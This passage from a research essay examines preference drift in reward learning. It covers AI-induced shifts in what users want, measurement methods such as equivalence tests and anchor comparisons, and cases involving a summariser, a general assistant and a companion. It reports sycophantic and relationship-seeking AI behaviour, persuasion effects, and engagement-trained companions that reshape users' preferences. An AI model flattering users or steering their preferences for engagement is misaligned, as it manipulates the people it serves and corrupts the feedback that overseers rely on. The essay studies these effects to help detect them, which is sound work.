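The sycophancy trial shows little sign that people's taste for flattery grew. They rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful throughout, but most ratings stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks. Only their sense of being understood grew, and it grew faster with the sycophantic AI. People seem to like flattery from the start. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 other people try three unlabelled styles, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Reward learning can therefore make a model sycophantic even if people's preferences don't change.

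The longest study of individuals is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, the researchers brought back 530 people who had rated answers in late 2023 for PRISM, the dataset with the South African president example. The share of them using AI every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% over those two years. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

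The 92% figure is only partly reassuring, because people may accept a statement presented as their own, as Wu's participants mostly did with swapped choices. People may also describe their preferences in the same general terms while their choices change. Someone who asked for "clear and honest" answers in 2023 could still want them in 2025 but have a different idea of how long a clear answer should be.

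Blind comparisons are more informative. The researchers trained one model on the pooled 2023 ratings and another that also adapted to each person's ratings. They then showed each participant four answers to a new prompt, including one from the original model.

| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Adapted to each person's 2023 ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings | 28.5% |
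| Starting model | 22.0% |
| Starting model, given a description of the person | 17.7% |

These results imply that, in a direct contest with the starting model, the adapted model would win 59% of the time and the pooled model 57%, corresponding to preference gaps of about 0.38 and 0.27. Ratings collected two years earlier could still improve a model for the people who gave them. Part of the advantage came from the trained models' longer answers, since each extra 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57.

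This doesn't mean that preferences stayed the same. A model trained on 2025 ratings might have won by more, and the comparison used new answers, so it doesn't show whether people would repeat their 2023 choices. It also can't separate AI's influence from everything else that happened in those two years. The Arena votes on unchanged models have the same problem, although they add evidence that the crowd's overall preferences between answers were stable for most of 2024.

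None of these studies randomly assigned people to different assistants and then had them choose between the same pairs of answers, which would measure induced drift directly. The evidence so far suggests that a month of use changes some preferences between answers by a few points, and not always toward what people have been using.

### Small pushes on many people

A sceptic could say that the persuasion experiments tell us little about ordinary assistants. The researchers told the models to persuade, picked issues on which people could be moved and paid participants to read long replies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A normal chatbot helps people write emails rather than arguing with them about the minimum wage. If even a deliberate attempt to persuade loses 86% of its effect within a year, accidental influence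 should be negligible.

This is a good argument about any one conversation, but people may have hundreds. Suppose a chatbot incidentally moves someone by half a point each week, 14% of each shift lasts, and what lasts adds up. After a year, that person would have moved by 52 × 0.5 × 0.14 = 3.6 points, about twice what remained of the deliberate persuasion.

The effects might not add up like this. In the sycophancy trial, the change in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and then persisted, so repetition may have maintained the effect rather than built on it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), by contrast, participants' rate of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% over a month. They may have trusted it more, or it may have given them better arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say future research should test whether repeated conversations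 sustain or compound the effects. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of persuasive conversations that 770 Italians had with AI in four waves, should help.

For reward learning, whether people's preferences shift in the same direction may matter more than how far each person's shift. If 10,000 raters each move by 1.9 points in random directions, their average typically moves by about 0.02 points, compared with 1.9 points if they all move in the same direction.

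Chatbots seem to push people in similar directions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Reward learning may be part of the reason. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings raised models' relationship-seeking by 0.63 points and their sycophancy by 0.50, also on ten-point scales. If developers all train on what people like in short conversations, their models are likely to behave in similar ways.

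A light penalty magnifies small preference gaps, so even a small shift shared across raters can have a large effect on the next model. Suppose raters are evenly divided between two answers that take opposite sides on an issue, and a lasting 1.9-point change in agreement means 51.9% of them now prefer one side. The preference gap is only 0.08, but with a penalty weight of 0.05, a policy that started evenly split would take that side 82% of the time. The example is deliberately unfavourable because it assumes that every rater has had the persuasive conversation and the developer does nothing to keep the model balanced.

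### Do newer models persuade more?

AI has become more persuasive over time, though not steadily. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI was no more persuasive than people on average and couldn't match professional debaters, but by 2026 it was beating champions. Chen, Kalla and Le found that models from 2025 were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier study had found no significant difference.

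Over a few years, however, how a company trains its model can affect persuasiveness more than the model's size does. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers thought the two were the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were both probably much larger. At 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, it would take more than a hundredfold increase to match that 3.5-point difference.

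Chen, Kalla and Le included Grok 4 in both of their studies, so successive models can be roughly compared against it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok 4 grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points when Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4. OpenAI's model went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 ahead when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, and Gemini's lead grew from 1.4 to 2.9. The newer model did better in all three comparisons, but the margins of error are several points wide, and the studies differed in design. Models in the first study argued only against raising the wage, while those in the second argued with people on both sides of the issue.

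The most recent models in any of these persuasion experiments were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the conversations ended in May 2026. Later models may be more persuasive, although there could be a limit to how many claims a person can absorb in 15 minutes. If models persuade mainly through the number of claims they make, a model that can produce better arguments may gain less persuasive power than its other abilities would suggest.

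A more persuasive model would give users a bigger push in each generation. If it also promoted what they already favoured, it could raise the carry-over factor. A larger share of the AI's effect lasted than of the human persuaders' effect (14% against 5%), but both shares are too uncertain to show that more persuasive arguments have longer-lasting effects. If the share that lasts stays the same, doubling the immediate effect would double what remains after ten months, from about 2 points to about 4.

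A model's ability to persuade also matters less than what developers reward it for. The relationship-seeking AI in the four-week trial ran on an open model from 2024 that was far less capable than the best systems, yet it changed what people wanted from AI. A much more capable model trained to give short, accurate answers might change those preferences less.

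## How would a developer check whether the assumption is safe for a given system?

However much data a developer collects, it can show only that preferences have changed by less than some amount, not that they haven't changed at all. The developer then has to argue that a change of that size wouldn't matter. The developer has to choose the amount before looking at the data, so that the results don't influence the choice.

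### Why finding no drift is not enough

If a developer compares only a few judgments from January and June, finding no statistically significant difference doesn't show that preferences are stable, because the comparison could easily have missed a large change. Drug regulators face the same problem. *Testing the Deviation of a High-dimensional Mean* (2026) points out that a trial with too few patients could fail to detect a difference between a generic drug and the original, and so let an unsafe drug onto the market.

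Equivalence tests start from the opposite presumption. In the usual version, which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists, the researcher first sets a limit δ below which a difference is too small to matter. The test then presumes that the true difference is at least δ until the data rule this out. At the usual 5% error rate, drift passes if

|estimated drift| + 1.645 × standard error < δ

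*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives the example of an experiment that tires people by making them carry heavy boxes. The researchers want to show that the boxes didn't also affect mood, and they treat any difference under half a point as negligible. The measured difference is 0.32 points. With 15 people in each group, the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so a meaningful difference remains possible. With 200 in each group, it runs from −0.50 to −0.14, just within the half-point limit. The larger study shows both that mood changed and that the change was too small to matter.

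By this standard, the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes on unchanged models would pass over seven months if the limit on drift in the average preference gap were 0.1, although nobody set that limit in advance. They wouldn't pass for two years of use, because the fastest drift consistent with the votes would add up to about 0.34 over that time.

### Choosing the limit

*Logistic Regression Equivalence* (2023) suggests that equivalence testing may change a study's design most by requiring researchers to fix the limit before collecting data. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this matters. For this dataset, 160 people planned a new experience, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. An experience counted as changing someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that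 rule, 17.5% of experiences did. The figure is 69.6% with a threshold of one point and 6.6% with a threshold of four, so a developer who chose the threshold after seeing the data could make preference change look common or rare.

It is better to derive the limit on preference drift from the decisions the system makes. If the policy always gives the top-scoring answer, a reversed ranking does little harm as long as people prefer the new favourite only slightly, as in Suk and Agarwal's work on significant shifts. Suppose the developer will accept an answer that loses to its rival up to 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of −0.1. A pair that started with a gap of 0.5 can then drift by 0.6 before the system needs to change.

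The limit is tighter for a policy trained with the usual penalty, especially a light one, because the policy magnifies small gaps. To keep an even split from shifting past 60 to 40, drift must stay below ln(1.5) × τ, or about 0.405 × τ, where τ is the penalty weight.

| Penalty weight τ | Largest acceptable drift | Comparisons needed in each of two waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 167,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 6,700 |
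| 1 | 0.41 | 420 |

The last column assumes independent comparisons that split about evenly, and gives the developer an 80% chance of passing if preferences haven't moved at all. With a light penalty, few developers would have the resources to check the near-ties. Changing the training so that it doesn't turn near-ties into strong habits would take fewer resources.

For the influence test, the limit has to come from users. Before people start using a system, the developer can ask them which changes in themselves they would object to. Someone might be happy to become stricter about factual errors but object to coming to like flattery even slightly more, so the limit may allow more change in one direction than the other.

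### Anchors, time splits and low-exposure raters

The most direct measurement is to show raters the same pairs of answers, called anchor comparisons, in every wave. The answers in each pair should differ in features that people might come to value differently, such as length, warmth and agreement with the user, and should not include facts that go out of date.

Each wave also needs to repeat some questions within a single session, in shuffled order as in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, to measure how much answers vary from noise alone. Without these repeats, the kind of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM could be mistaken for drift. The main estimate from Li and colleagues lacks such a baseline because it leaves out planned experiences that were delayed or cancelled, which could have shown how much the ratings would have changed without the experience.

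AI raters would be cheaper, but they are poor substitutes for people when the developer needs to follow individuals. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate each participant. The simulated raters ranked the four models in nearly the same overall order as people did. But even when shown a participant's own conversations, they picked that person's favourite only 40% of the time, whereas the person's own scores from the same session identified it 69% of the time.

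Anchors still record only a reader's reaction to the page. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* proposes collecting a second judgment after the user has had a chance to act on the answer. Its browser extension asks for ratings after a conversation about, say, travel, checks for a related email, and then asks again, on average 44 hours later. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Trust fell in the eight-person trial (p = 0.045), but the drop would not be statistically significant after correcting for the five qualities tested. Nobody re-rated a conversation at a random time, so the trial can't separate the effect of events from ordinary inconsistency in ratings. A developer who adopted the method could easily add follow-ups at random times.

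A developer can run a time-split test without collecting new judgments, by training a reward model on earlier data and testing it on later data, as Keswani and colleagues did with their sessions. Accuracy can fall even if the old model still ranks the answers correctly. For example, if the reward gap between two answers narrows from 1.0 to 0.5, the old model's agreement with raters falls from 73% to 62%, but a model trained on the latest data would also reach only 62%. The developer should therefore compare the old model with a new one trained on the same amount of recent data, and worry only if the new one does better.

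Anchors and time splits both measure total drift. To isolate induced drift, the developer can give the same anchors to regular users and to people who have hardly used the system, and compare how far each group has moved. The comparison works only if AI hasn't also influenced the low-exposure group. Suppose AI has moved regular users by 0.30 and the low-exposure group by 0.20, because both groups read text that AI helped write. The developer would see a difference of 0.10 and miss two-thirds of the induced drift.

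| Measurement | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated anchors | Total drift since the first wave | The cause, and any drift before the first wave |
| Time split | Whether old judgments still rank new answers well | The cause, and any influence already present in the old data |
| Users compared with low-exposure raters | Induced drift found only in users | Induced drift that has reached both groups |
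| Random assignment to two versions | Drift caused by the difference between the versions | Drift that both versions cause |

Low-exposure raters are also becoming scarce. Among the 530 people in PRISM-X, the share who had never used a language model before the study fell from 19.4% in 2023 to 2.1% in 2025, or from about 103 people to 11. Anchor judgments collected now will therefore be valuable later, because they are a fixed reference point. Comparing today's low-exposure raters with those judgments would reveal the missing 0.20, but not how much of it AI had caused.

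After release, a developer also needs an alarm for when preferences drift too far. Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020), in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?*, give a test for whether a slowly changing average has ever moved more than a set amount from a reference point, such as its starting value. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) offers a newer method for the same kind of problem. In tests like these, the default assumption is that drift is small, so a developer can't treat the lack of an alarm as confirmation that it is.

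### The cost of being wrong in each direction

If a developer wrongly assumes that preferences are stable, the system will serve outdated ones. A developer who mistakenly assumes drift will underuse good data, for example by using Son and colleagues' method, which gives old comparisons less weight, or will retrain the system on changes that were only noise.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) measured some of these drawbacks. Its method chooses which of several AI answers to show each user and learns from the rating. A user who starts wanting detailed answers instead of concise ones still wants the facts to be right, so the method is designed to forget selectively. When a rating is surprisingly far from the prediction, the method lowers its confidence about similar cases and explores them again, but keeps its confidence elsewhere.

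They tested it on ratings from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). The data was collected over a single month, so they had to create the drift artificially by reversing some users' ratings, so that the best answer became the worst. The table shows the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | No drift | Half of users reversed | Three-quarters reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that never updates | 0.664 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
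| Model that updates and always picks its best guess | 0.684 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

When preferences were stable, allowing for change lowered PEARL's score by 0.003, which was not statistically significant. When half the users reversed their preferences, a model that never updated did no better than random choice. Methods that forgot everything at the same rate, keeping only the latest 200 to 1,000 observations, scored between 0.544 and 0.560, well below the simple updating model.

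These reversals are far more extreme than anything in the Arena votes, and the scores come from the tenth pass through the same interactions. After one pass, with half the users reversed, PEARL's lead over the simple updating model was 0.004 and not significant. With a quarter reversed, the simple model was ahead.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested gradual drift, in which 75% of users changed over three passes and then stayed the same. They did not test drift that continues indefinitely, which they call unrealistic because "preferences stabilize after a transition period". They give no data for this claim, although PEARL's advantage depends on it. While preferences were still changing, the simple updating model scored higher than PEARL (0.603 against 0.595 on the third pass). PEARL moved ahead only after preferences had settled, finishing at 0.641 against 0.605. The claim is plausible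 for someone adjusting to a new job, but less plausible for standards that rise with every new generation of AI. On Arena, rejections of unchanged models were still rising after more than a year.

PEARL brought almost no improvement for the third of users whose ratings were hardest to predict even without drift. For people like these, a surprising rating is only weak evidence that their preferences have changed. Adapting quickly also doesn't address induced drift. If an assistant has taught its users to enjoy flattery, PEARL will learn the new taste sooner, and its measured reward will go up.

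Missing induced drift is therefore harder to undo than retraining unnecessarily. Unnecessary retraining wastes money and some accuracy, and more data repairs both. Unnoticed drift can carry over into the judgments used to train the next model, so a developer should demand stronger evidence before ruling it out.

### A summariser trained once

Suppose a developer collects comparisons for six weeks, trains a summariser and leaves it unchanged for two years. The ranking test probably passes for accuracy and for covering the main point, since people are unlikely to start preferring summaries that leave out the main point. It is less certain to pass for length and tone. The reward test can pass at release and fail later, because the Arena figures can't rule out a drift of 0.34 over two years.

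The influence test is the easiest to pass here. Training gave the summariser no reward for changing its readers, and no later model learns from those readers. Regular use might still change what people expect from a summary, but a few hundred anchor comparisons every quarter would reveal any large shift.

Fixed preferences would be the wrong starting assumption for a summariser that adapts to each reader. *PREFER* (2026) describes one for reviews and tests it on a simulated user whose interest shifts from one aspect to another. The system's estimates lag behind these shifts because it receives feedback only after each summary.

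### A general assistant retrained every few months

A general assistant trained on fresh comparisons should stay close to what its current raters want, so it can pass the reward test at each release. It should mostly pass the ranking test too, except on near-ties, where a light penalty exaggerates small differences. Old thumbs-up data is still riskier than old comparisons.

We don't know whether the assistant passes the influence test, and retraining makes it harder to find out. A time split could give excellent results because users and the model have changed together. The best check is to keep a random group of new users on the previous version for three months and then give everyone the same anchors. At a limit of 0.1, this would take about 1,100 people per group if each makes ten comparisons and personal gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a small experiment for a product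 with millions of users. Moving everyone to the same version and repeating the anchors later would show how much of the difference between the groups lasts, which is one part of the carry-over factor.

### A companion trained for continued use

If a developer trains an AI companion to keep people coming back, training rewards any change in a user that makes her return more often. The companion should count as failing the influence test until the developer shows that such changes are small. We don't know how large they are over years of use, because the trials of companion-like AI lasted only three or four weeks.

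The reward test fails because use is a poor measure of preference. In PRISM-X, the model that people spoke to first or engaged with most matched their stated preference in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

Memory alone may not help a companion much with the ranking test, because the companion can still miss changes in what a user wants. Li and colleagues tested 25 models on simulated users who each had six months of conversations. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. When such a preference had changed, all 25 models chose the outdated answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options. The best model answered 52.8% of all the five-option questions correctly. The researchers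 had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, so ordinary conversations would be easier. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points. A companion could get much of that benefit by asking users from time to time whether they still want what they once asked for.

### Checkable answers and written principles

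On correctness, a system rewarded for solving maths problems or writing programs that pass their test suites does well on all three tests, because that reward doesn't depend on raters' preferences. Someone still has to update the answer key when facts change. It is unknown whether the length and tone of the system's answers pass, since those still depend on raters.

Written principles are another way to replace estimated preferences. Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution, published in January 2026, that mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. When values change, the company can revise the text instead of collecting judgments and estimating preferences again. Users who have come to enjoy flattery don't change the text by enjoying it, which removes one way for influenced users to affect the next model. A revision is also easier to inspect than a shift in a reward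 model's scores because people can read what changed.

The reward test hardly applies to a text, because a text contains no estimated gaps. The ranking test can fail if values change and nobody revises the document, or if the model that judges answers against it starts to apply the same sentence differently. AI judges sometimes change. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) repeated a set of shopping choices with the same three models about seven weeks apart. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant drift, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had become more likely to pick products from the top row. Developers can check for this quickly by giving every new judge the same anchors, since an AI model can answer thousands in a day.

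Written principles can fail the influence test if the developer also trains on user ratings, because judgments that AI has influenced can still shape the next model. The people who revise the principles use AI too, and their revisions may reflect preferences it has changed. A principle of respecting what the user wants also makes the model's behaviour depend on the user's preferences, including any that the model has changed.
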